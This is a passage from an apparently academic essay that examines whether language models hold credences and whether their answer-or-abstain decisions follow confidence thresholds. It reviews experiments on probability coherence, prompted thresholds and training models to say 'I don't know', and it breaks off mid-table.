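With a threshold of 0.5, the ratio makes the model appear to believe strangely little, since it accepts neither the claim nor its negation in about two-fifths of the pairs. For the label "entailment", the ratio averaged 0.11 for the claim that the label applied and only 0.42 for the claim that it did not. The stated probabilities instead make the model appear to believe contradictions often. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of measurement, not only from the model's underlying judgement. They used one wording for each negation and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so other conditions might give different results.

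Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But when they asked about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. A set of scores can therefore pass the negation test and still be incoherent.

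### Calibration and coherence in experiments

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained language models on artificial texts and measured how far their degrees of belief broke the rules of probability. The models were inconsistent at first, but became more coherent after further training on text they had generated themselves. This suggests that training can make models more coherent, though it does not follow that ordinary training does.

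*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared three scores for a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Calibration error is a kind of average gap between the scores and the share of answers that were right.

| Score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

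Stated probability and P(True) were nearly always close to 1, whether or not the answer was right. This made them look coherent on some tests. For example, the probability that two things are both true should equal the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and scores of 1 always satisfy this rule. But the model also gave scores close to 1 to answers that could not all be right. When Matta and colleagues added up the stated probabilities of the different answers to a question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

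Agreement did much better on calibration and ranking, but it failed another test. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as "Where was Emmy Noether's father born?", and compared the model's confidence on each question with its confidence on the last step alone, "Where was Max Noether born?" The last step should be easier, yet the model's confidence was lower on it for 31% of questions. They interpret this as a violation of the rules of probability.

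Some of these cases may be coherent, though. Suppose a model is wrongly certain that Noether's father was Felix Klein, and is 95% confident that Klein was born in Düsseldorf. It could then coherently be 95% confident in "Düsseldorf" as the answer to the full question, even if it is only 60% confident about where Max Noether was born. The 31% is therefore better evidence that the scores are an unreliable guide to difficulty than that the model's credences are incoherent. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that the frequencies of sampled answers may not match the model's credences at all.

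Newer models do much better on some tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven frontier models for probabilities in separate conversations, so that they could not adjust their answers to fit earlier ones. In one problem, a newspaper reports that a factory will not close. From the records provided, the newspaper has a 0.258 probability of being careful and 0.742 of being careless. The factory has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. A model is coherent on this problem if its own answers satisfy the same equation, even if they are wrong.

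GPT-6.1 Sol missed by an average of 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Yet all seven models nearly always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possibilities summed to 1. The comparison used only 90 such tests per model, so the ranking may change with more data.

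Exact coherence may be too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities it tested were exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments typically made the rest coherent. For the Lockean thesis, a small inconsistency matters mainly near the threshold. If a model's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1.02, the error could affect whether the model should believe a claim in which its credence is 0.74, but would hardly matter if its credence were 0.95.

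Incoherence can also be useful to engineers. In Potash's experiment, the answers least consistent with a model's other answers had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the consistent answers. A system could therefore abstain when its probabilities are inconsistent, which can be checked without knowing the right answer.

### Whether a credence guides the model

The best evidence for a guiding role comes from Smolin and Wilder. They gave nine language models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked the models 16 separate questions, three about how likely the event was and 13 about what decision to make, such as whether to test the patient.

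They then assumed that all 16 replies reflected a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other replies together, which is a reason to simply ask a capable model how confident it is.

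Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to accept a bet that won two points or lost one. A model that maximizes its expected score should use a threshold of one third in all three cases. Weaker models often required a higher degree of belief before they would bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions, and the description made little difference to it.

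One might object that the replies are related only because they are about the same case, just as two doctors who read the same patient's notes will often make similar decisions without sharing a credence. The experiment with separate passages of reasoning partly answers this. Predictions were generally better when all the replies followed the same passage than when they followed different passages about the same case, so something besides the facts of the case linked the replies. It could be a credence or just the text of the passage, which the model read before each reply.

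Whether this is enough depends on what a credence is. Smolin and Wilder draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. On that view, there is a good case that the most capable models have credences, at least about cases like these. Keeling and Street think the researchers they discuss use "credence" in a stronger sense, to mean a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Successful predictions are evidence for such a state but don't prove that it exists.

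### Selective prediction without credences

An engineer can reply that this question doesn't matter for abstention, because a cutoff needs only a score that predicts which answers are right. Suppose a model answers questions about mathematicians' birthplaces, and she scores each answer by how many encyclopedias have an article on that mathematician. If the model is more often right about famous mathematicians, withholding its low-scoring answers will reduce its error rate, even though nobody would call the number of encyclopedias the model's credence.

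This deflationary reply seems correct, though incomplete. Conformal guarantees hold whatever the source of the scores, and a risk-coverage curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Engineers can therefore use both without first settling whether language models have credences.

But the reply gives up most of the Lockean reading. Without credences, an answer-or-abstain rule shares only the structure of the Lockean thesis, in which an all-or-nothing response depends on whether a number reaches a threshold. A smoke alarm has the same structure, since it sounds when the smoke is thick enough, but it does not believe that there is a fire.

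The thesis can still apply to the person who uses the system. If the track record of similar scores gives her a credence of 0.82 in "Erlangen" and the threshold is 0.75, it is rational for her to believe it. The score is then evidence for her, like a barometer reading, and has to be calibrated but does not have to be anyone's degree of belief. This is probably the safest way to connect abstention cutoffs with the Lockean thesis, though it makes the user the believer instead of the model.

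The deflationary reply is less convincing when the cutoff is in the prompt. Anyone who tells a model to answer only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be correct is assuming that the model has its own estimate of that probability. "I don't know" is also a claim about the speaker. If code outside the model prints those words because too few encyclopedias mention a mathematician, they may be false, since the model may be able to answer the question.

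## Do language models answer when their own confidence passes a threshold?

When a language model, rather than outside code, decides whether to answer, only experiments can show whether its decisions follow a threshold. The threshold view equates belief with high enough confidence. The corresponding hypothesis about behaviour is that a model gives an answer exactly when its confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold, which might come from the prompt or from training.

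### What the hypothesis predicts

If a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, it should abstain more often on questions where its confidence is low, and raising its confidence should make it abstain less. Coverage, the share of questions it answers, should never rise when the stated threshold rises, because a higher threshold can only exclude answers. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. If its confidence in the answer "Erlangen" is 0.82, it should answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 and abstain at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99.

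Across those five thresholds there are 32 possible patterns of answers and abstentions, and only six have all the answers before all the abstentions. Someone who tossed a fair coin at each threshold would break this ordering on about 81% of questions (26 out of 32). But a model that ignores the threshold and makes the same decision every time, such as always abstaining, never breaks it. A stricter requirement is that the model switch from answering to abstaining where the threshold equals its confidence.

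The predictions about coverage and ordering also assume that stating a threshold doesn't change the model's confidence. It might, because the model generates its reply from a prompt that includes the threshold.

### GPT-4o's own cutoff

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, describes four experiments inspired by studies in which animals can choose whether to take a test. The researchers gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options each. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate".

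In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recalibrated the model's probabilities on 1,000 other questions and used the probability of the option it picked as its confidence. They measured confidence at this stage so that a later decision to abstain could not influence it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right on 63.7% of the questions.

In the second phase, GPT-4o could abstain as a fifth option but was given no threshold. It got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Abstaining on so many questions raised its accuracy on the ones it answered only to 69.1%. If it would otherwise have picked the same options as before, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

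GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would decline. An extra ten percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence.

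The transition around that point was gradual. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o abstained on roughly 62% of questions at a confidence of 67%, and on roughly 38% at a confidence of 87%. With a strict threshold at 77%, these figures would be 100% and 0%. However, a strict threshold would also produce a gradual curve if the researchers' measure of confidence only roughly matches the quantity that the model compares with its threshold.

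The 77% figure is less secure than the finding that confidence matters, because it depends on which other predictors the statistical model includes. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients put the point of indifference at 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. The prompt also encouraged caution by saying that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model that follows this advice will require more confidence to answer than it otherwise might, so 77% isn't a fixed property of GPT-4o.

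Other models behaved differently with the same prompt. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstained on 27% of questions and had a point of indifference near 38%. Abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models the researchers analysed. They also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

### Changing confidence from inside

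Confidence might predict abstention without causing it, so in the third phase the researchers intervened on Gemma directly, using a technique called activation steering. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, just before it answered. They averaged these separately for 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all correctly. Subtracting the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one gave a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction to the activations while Gemma works on a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

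On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

This is the best evidence that something inside a model controls whether it answers, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the abstention option. The abstention option had an average probability of 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group, so the direction could partly represent a tendency to pick option 5. The researchers chose this method to capture the confidence signal that operates while the model is deciding whether to abstain.

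They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into decisions. But Gemma always picks its most probable option, so moving probability away from "abstain" is nearly the same as abstaining less, and it is unsurprising that this shift accounts for most of the effect. A more convincing test would be to take the direction from the first phase, when the model could not abstain, and check whether that direction still changed abstention in the second phase.

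### Thresholds in the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct. The model had to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, the request for an oracle's help.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, as the hypothesis predicts, but it did not switch where it should have. The fitted point of indifference is

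threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both figures in percentage points. The hypothesis requires a threshold equal to the confidence.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Threshold at which it should switch | Threshold at which it was indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o should answer when its confidence is 80% and the stated threshold is 60%, but by this formula it will usually abstain. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A model that followed the instruction would never abstain at that threshold, because even a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

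The oracle may explain part of this, because a model that aims for correct answers has a reason to defer to a source that knows them all, whatever the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gives more weight to avoiding errors than to avoiding unnecessary abstentions. Either way, the threshold in the prompt was only one influence on its decisions.

The multiplier of 1.80 means GPT-4o gave its own confidence nearly twice as much weight as the stated threshold. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. DeepSeek's is close to the 1.0 the hypothesis requires, though a model with a multiplier of exactly 1.0 could still switch between abstaining and answering too early or too late on every question.

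Gemma almost never abstained with the original prompt. Its abstention rate stayed below 5% until the threshold reached 80%, and the stated threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, they used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate at that threshold, which was 100%. Selecting a prompt this way is reasonable for testing whether Gemma *can* use a stated threshold, but it gives little evidence of how Gemma would respond to an instruction that an ordinary user might write.

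### Two confidence signals

A model's confidence can be measured in more than one way, although the hypothesis refers to it as a single quantity. In the first phase, the researchers also asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, each measure helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the other.

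So a cutoff on either measure alone would misdescribe how these models decide. The threshold view might still be right if both measures are rough readings of a single state. Results from Gemma support this. Its activations just before it answered accounted for 58% of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its ratings. Once the activations were known, each measure helped little in predicting the other.

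But this does not show that the activations contain a single number. They could contain one quantity tied to choosing an answer and another tied to judging it, and Kumaran and colleagues favour an account of this kind. The model might combine the two into an overall confidence and compare that with a threshold, or each might affect the decision separately. In the second case, nothing in the model would correspond neatly to a Lockean credence.

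### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the full SimpleQA test in February 2026. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In one condition, they saw only the question. In the others, the prompt stated the credit for abstaining, which set the threshold at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 (equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9).

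The models' scores without a stated rule imply that Gemini abstained on about 1% of questions, Grok on 4%, GPT-5 on 7% and Claude on 33%. When the prompt stated a threshold, the models abstained more as it rose, in all cases but one. The prediction about coverage therefore holds fairly well for these models.

The table shows average scores per question, with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer. The deduction is the same in every column, so the difference between the first two columns of scores shows the effect of telling the model about the penalty.

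| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models. For the last column, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The scores in the previous column are all above zero, so withholding more answers at random would have lowered them. The agreement check raised them, so the extra answers withheld must have been more likely than average to be wrong. The models had given some of these answers when deciding for themselves whether to abstain.

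With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will follow a threshold of 0.9 perfectly and still lose points. Its low score would reflect bad calibration and would not count against the hypothesis. But a model with accurate confidence that ignored the instruction could get the same score. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the models' confidence separately, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

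Other evaluations penalize errors without testing whether models respond to a threshold. Kalai and colleagues mention the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This score rewards sensible abstention, but because the penalty is fixed, it can't show whether a model would change its decisions if the penalty changed.

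### Naming the abstention reply

Moon set out to distinguish following a threshold from simply abstaining more often. The main experiments used 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages in the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions called for short written answers, and the prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' words. In some prompts, Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

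This line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, and from 4% to 54% even without any threshold. Changing the threshold had a much smaller effect. The table shows abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints and for four other models that Moon tested.

| Model | Rule only, threshold 0.5 | Rule only, threshold 0.9 | Reply named, threshold 0.5 | Reply named, threshold 0.9 |
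|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but average abstention among the 12 checkpoints fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but Mistral, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

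Small changes in wording also had larger effects than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as points lost for errors, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only permitted the model to say "I don't know". It was 9% when the prompt asked for a reply of a few words, so the effect of the "I abstain" line does not seem to come only from limiting the reply's length.

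### Broken orderings and gloomy beliefs

A model that answers a question at one threshold should also answer it at every lower threshold. Moon checked this ordering question by question at five thresholds. Without the extra line, checkpoints broke the ordering on between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions, with an average of 13.5%. The checkpoint with the highest rate broke it about half as often as a model that tossed a coin at each threshold would. If a model followed the stated thresholds, no fixed set of credences, however badly calibrated, could produce these violations.

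The violations may depend on what counts as an abstention. A language model graded the replies and often counted a reply as an abstention even when its first sentence did not declare one. Under a simpler rule that checked the first sentence only for phrases like "I don't know", the checkpoints of the model OLMo 3 broke the ordering on 32% to 54% of questions, while no other checkpoint exceeded 2.3%. Moon also warns that random variation in the decisions could add reversals, and that the stated threshold might change what the model believes.

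With the "I abstain" line, decisions were nearly always in order, since models that almost never answer have few chances to break the order. These models could even be following the threshold, if their confidence is very low. For the final version of OLMo 3, it would need to be below 0.5 on 483 of the 500 questions. When told never to abstain, the model was right on 32% of those 483, so low confidence would often have been appropriate, but not on nearly all of them. With recalibrated P(True) as the confidence score and a cutoff of 0.5, the 12 checkpoints would have answered 46% of questions on average, with 71% of those answers right.

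The confidence that models state in words does not support the hypothesis either. Moon compared how often models answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold and when it was below. If they followed that confidence, they would answer every question in the first group and none in the second, a difference of 100 percentage points. The average difference was 6 points. However, the models nearly always reported very high confidence, which left little variation for their decisions to track. The difference also disappeared when Moon used the simpler method of identifying abstentions.

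### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare the estimate with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon gave the model the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule again. The model then either gave the answer or abstained. If the stated probability for "Erlangen" is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

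Moon used seven probabilities from 20% to 95%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should change the decision at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, but not at 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon's measure is the average fall in the probability of giving the answer in the first four cases minus the average fall in the other three. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

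A model may not adopt a probability it is given. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the supplied figure, so they may still have been acting on their own confidence. But the OLMo 3 checkpoints relied almost entirely on the supplied figure and still hardly responded to the threshold, so their main difficulty seems to be applying the rule.

When Moon removed the question and answer and described only an unspecified quiz, the average score rose to 0.182. Two larger models did better even with the question present: Phi-4 scored 0.31 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.46. Yet the abstention rates of these same models changed by only about 3 points when they had to judge their own answers. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt evidently does not necessarily apply a threshold to its own confidence.

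### Why the experiments disagree

If both results are taken at face value, Kumaran and colleagues found models that use thresholds imperfectly, and Moon found models that hardly use them. The range of thresholds does not explain the difference. On the curve fitted to GPT-4o, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases abstention from about 53% to 80% on questions where the model's confidence is 80%. The same increase had almost no effect in Moon's experiments.

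Part of the difference comes from the models themselves. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, using the same kind of prompt as Kalai and colleagues. None of them abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models generally did. The question sets were not identical, but they were similar enough to suggest that more capable models respond better to the threshold. Size alone does not explain the difference, since OLMo 3.1 has 32 billion parameters and its abstention rate barely changed.

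Task format and wording also matter. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with abstention as a numbered option, and their prompt told the model to choose an answer, estimate its probability, and compare that with the threshold. Moon's prompts simply stated the rule. By Moon's account, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that stating larger penalties made frontier models refuse more multiple-choice questions, though not in the way that would have maximized their scores. The models chose better when the researchers posed the decision on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected value. This is consistent with models needing help with the steps, but that can't fully explain the results, because Gemma received step-by-step instructions in both of its prompts and responded well to only one.

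Two other studies that Moon describes suggest that the size of the stakes matters less than having the option to abstain. In RiskEval, models abstained about as often when the stated penalty increased, but applying a cutoff afterwards to their own stated confidence improved their scores. The models had given usable estimates but had not acted on them. In I-CALM, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, where the stated threshold was itself the reward for abstaining and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that models may respond much more to whether abstention earns a reward than to the size of that reward.

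Confidence helps determine whether a model answers, at least in the larger models, and most frontier models answer fewer questions as the stated threshold rises. Both findings fit the weaker hypothesis that confidence makes answering more likely. The stronger hypothesis, that a model answers exactly when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold, fails for GPT-4o and the small models. None of these experiments tests it properly on the frontier models, because a poor score could also come from overconfidence.

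The line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, though it contains no information about the stakes or the evidence. This is more naturally explained by a change in how readily the models say "I abstain" than by a change in what they believe about the answer. A defender of the threshold view could reply that models have thresholds of their own, which the prompt influences but does not set. Many Lockeans do let the threshold for belief change with the stakes, as in the case of the bank. But if a formatting instruction unrelated to the stakes could shift a threshold that far, it would be hard to see why it should count as a threshold for belief.

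## What changes when a model is trained to say "I don't know"?

Developers can also teach a model to abstain by training it further, which changes the model itself and not just its instructions. Suppose a model answers "Erlangen" with a confidence of 0.82 when asked where Noether was born, but replies "I don't know" after such training. Its confidence may have fallen to 0.6, below its threshold of 0.75, or its confidence may be unchanged and its threshold may have risen to 0.9. It may also have learned only a habit of replying "I don't know" to questions about mathematicians' birthplaces, whatever its confidence.

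For a Lockean, only a fall in the model's confidence clearly removes a belief. A higher threshold would also remove one if it is a threshold for belief and not just for answering. A change only in how the model speaks would leave its beliefs as they were.

### Telling the changes apart

To check whether training changed the model's confidence, a researcher can tell it never to abstain and compare its P(True) for the same answers before and after training. If P(True) is the same but the model now abstains at higher values than before, the threshold has probably risen. A real threshold should also stay the same when the researcher rewords the instruction that states it.

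Training may have changed only how the model talks if its abstention depends more on a question's topic or phrasing than on its confidence, or if an irrelevant instruction stops it from abstaining. Another test is to train the model on a record of which questions a different model gets wrong. If this works as well as training on a record of its own mistakes, the model has probably learned which questions are hard in general, without using its own confidence.

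Confidence scores can change even when a model learns nothing new about the questions. Moon compared four open models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before, and a standard recalibration removed nearly all of the difference. After such training, a model with a fixed confidence threshold would answer more questions without being any better at answering them.

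### Training on examples

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They then trained it to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

This method has an implicit threshold. If a model is right on 70% of questions of some kind, 70% of its training examples of that kind end in "sure", so it should learn to give "sure" a probability of about 0.7. If it writes whichever word is more probable, it will write "sure" when its chance of being right is above one half. An engineer can also use the probability of "sure" as a confidence score and apply a different cutoff.

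Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which rises when more answers are right and when right answers rank above wrong ones. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to say "I don't know" scored 68.9% on subjects covered in training, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar topics in another question set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6%, below the 78.1% it got from ordinary fine-tuning.

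In a variant, Zhang and colleagues asked the model each training question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". This fixes the share of questions labelled unsure instead of setting a threshold, so half would get the label even if the model were right on 95% of them. Average precision was still usually higher than with an ordinary model scored by agreement among ten answers at test time. They also found that the variant improved calibration. They suggest that when a model learns to predict its own uncertainty, its internal representations change in ways that also help it answer. These results are some evidence that the training changes the model's confidence and not only what it says, though average precision can't separate better confidence from better answers.

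Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) set an explicit threshold in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each TriviaQA question and, in the main experiments, counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They used a fixed refusal as the training reply to every other question. This standard is strict, since a question that the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing (0.9¹⁰). To pass half the time, a question needs a success rate of about 93%.

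After this training, the model refused most questions labelled unknown, but also some labelled known under the same strict standard. Preference optimization reduced these unnecessary refusals. At best, the model responded correctly to 79% of test questions, by answering known ones or refusing unknown ones. The more questions the researchers labelled unknown, the more the model refused. This could be because a threshold moved with the training labels, or because the model became more likely to refuse in general.

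### A reward with a threshold built in

Reinforcement learning can train a model to abstain without a list of questions it should decline. The model tries many replies, and training makes the ones that earn higher rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is above 0.5. A hospital that wanted a threshold of 0.9 would have to raise the penalty to 9 and retrain the model.

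The method compares a model's replies to the same question. A right reply earns a reward of 1, a wrong reply −1 and an abstention 0. Suppose the model gives eight replies, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. The average reward is (1 − 4)/8, or −0.375. The abstentions are above average, so training makes them more likely. If four replies are right, one is wrong and three are abstentions, the average is 0.375 and training makes abstention less likely.

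The threshold of 0.5 therefore applies to how often the model succeeds on a question, whatever confidence it reports. Wei and colleagues' formula penalizes abstention only in groups where right answers outnumber wrong ones, although they describe abstention as penalized in any group that contains a correct answer.

They also tried a two-way reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Like accuracy-only grading, this favours guessing. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

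| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62.3% |
| Examples with "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 62.7% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 39.8% |

Training on examples and training with the three-way reward produced nearly the same number of abstentions, but only the reward made the given answers more reliable. After training on examples, the model's abstentions looked almost random. Training on examples worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it reduced errors among given answers from 73.0% to 53.6%, but the three-way reward reduced them further, to 41.0%.

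However, the two methods trained the model towards very different thresholds. Wei and colleagues based the examples on R-Tuning but labelled a question "I don't know" only if the model failed on all 256 attempts. A question the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of avoiding that label. The examples therefore trained the model to answer almost anything it could get right, whereas the reward favoured answers that were more likely to be right than wrong.

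The three-way reward did not make the model follow its threshold on every dataset. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four, Llama got 8.2% of questions right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored better under its training reward by never answering. Because the threshold was always 0.5, we can't tell from these results whether the model had learned to compare its confidence with a threshold or just to recognize hard questions.

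Training of this kind can also lead a model to abstain on everything. If all eight replies are abstentions, they all earn 0 and none is above average, so the comparison gives the model no reason to start answering again. Moon cites Che and colleagues (2026) for the finding that reinforcement learning with an abstention option can collapse in this way.

Rewarding only correct answers has the opposite risk. This may affect reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and are often trained with rewards for correct results. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), includes questions with missing information or false premises, and according to its subtitle, reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. Moon tested two reasoning versions of OLMo 3 on questions that do have answers. At a stated threshold of 0.75, one abstained on 35% of 100 questions, and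 about half of those abstentions were replies that ran out of space before finishing. The ordinary version abstained on 69%. The other reasoning version abstained on 20% of 200 questions, compared with 70% for the ordinary version, and scored much worse. But the versions also differ in other parts of their training, so the reward may not be the cause.

### Several thresholds in one model

A more flexible model would read the threshold in its prompt and act on it, but training has had limited success in producing one. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on several penalties and found that it responded only weakly to them. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat an external cutoff when penalties were high. A company could keep several models for its different users, but each would still have a built-in threshold.

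*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning with stated thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. Training cut coverage on TriviaQA from 79.4% to between 27.5% and 46.3%, depending on the version, and raised the average score from −0.141 to roughly zero. But coverage still hardly changed with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points in the best-scoring version, and by 2.2 points in a control version whose prompts varied the threshold but whose reward always used 0.75.

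The experiment also compared larger groups of replies with smaller ones, several thresholds per question with a single one, and a reward matched to the stated threshold with the fixed reward. Each change improved the average score, but none did so in all three training runs, and all the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the difficulty comes from the reward. At a threshold of 0.60, a right answer earns 0.40 points and a wrong one loses 0.60. At 0.90, a right answer earns 0.10 and a wrong one loses 0.90. The difference is 1 point at any threshold, so if all eight replies in a group are answers, their rewards relative to one another are the same at both thresholds. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

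Moon avoided this problem by training OLMo 3 7B on examples whose prompts stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. For each of 2,276 TriviaQA questions, the target was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. Moon later repeated the experiment with four thresholds. The table shows both trained versions' coverage on new questions. It also shows coverage for the rule they were meant to imitate, which applies an external cutoff to the original model's recalibrated P(True).

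| Stated threshold | Trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | External cutoff |
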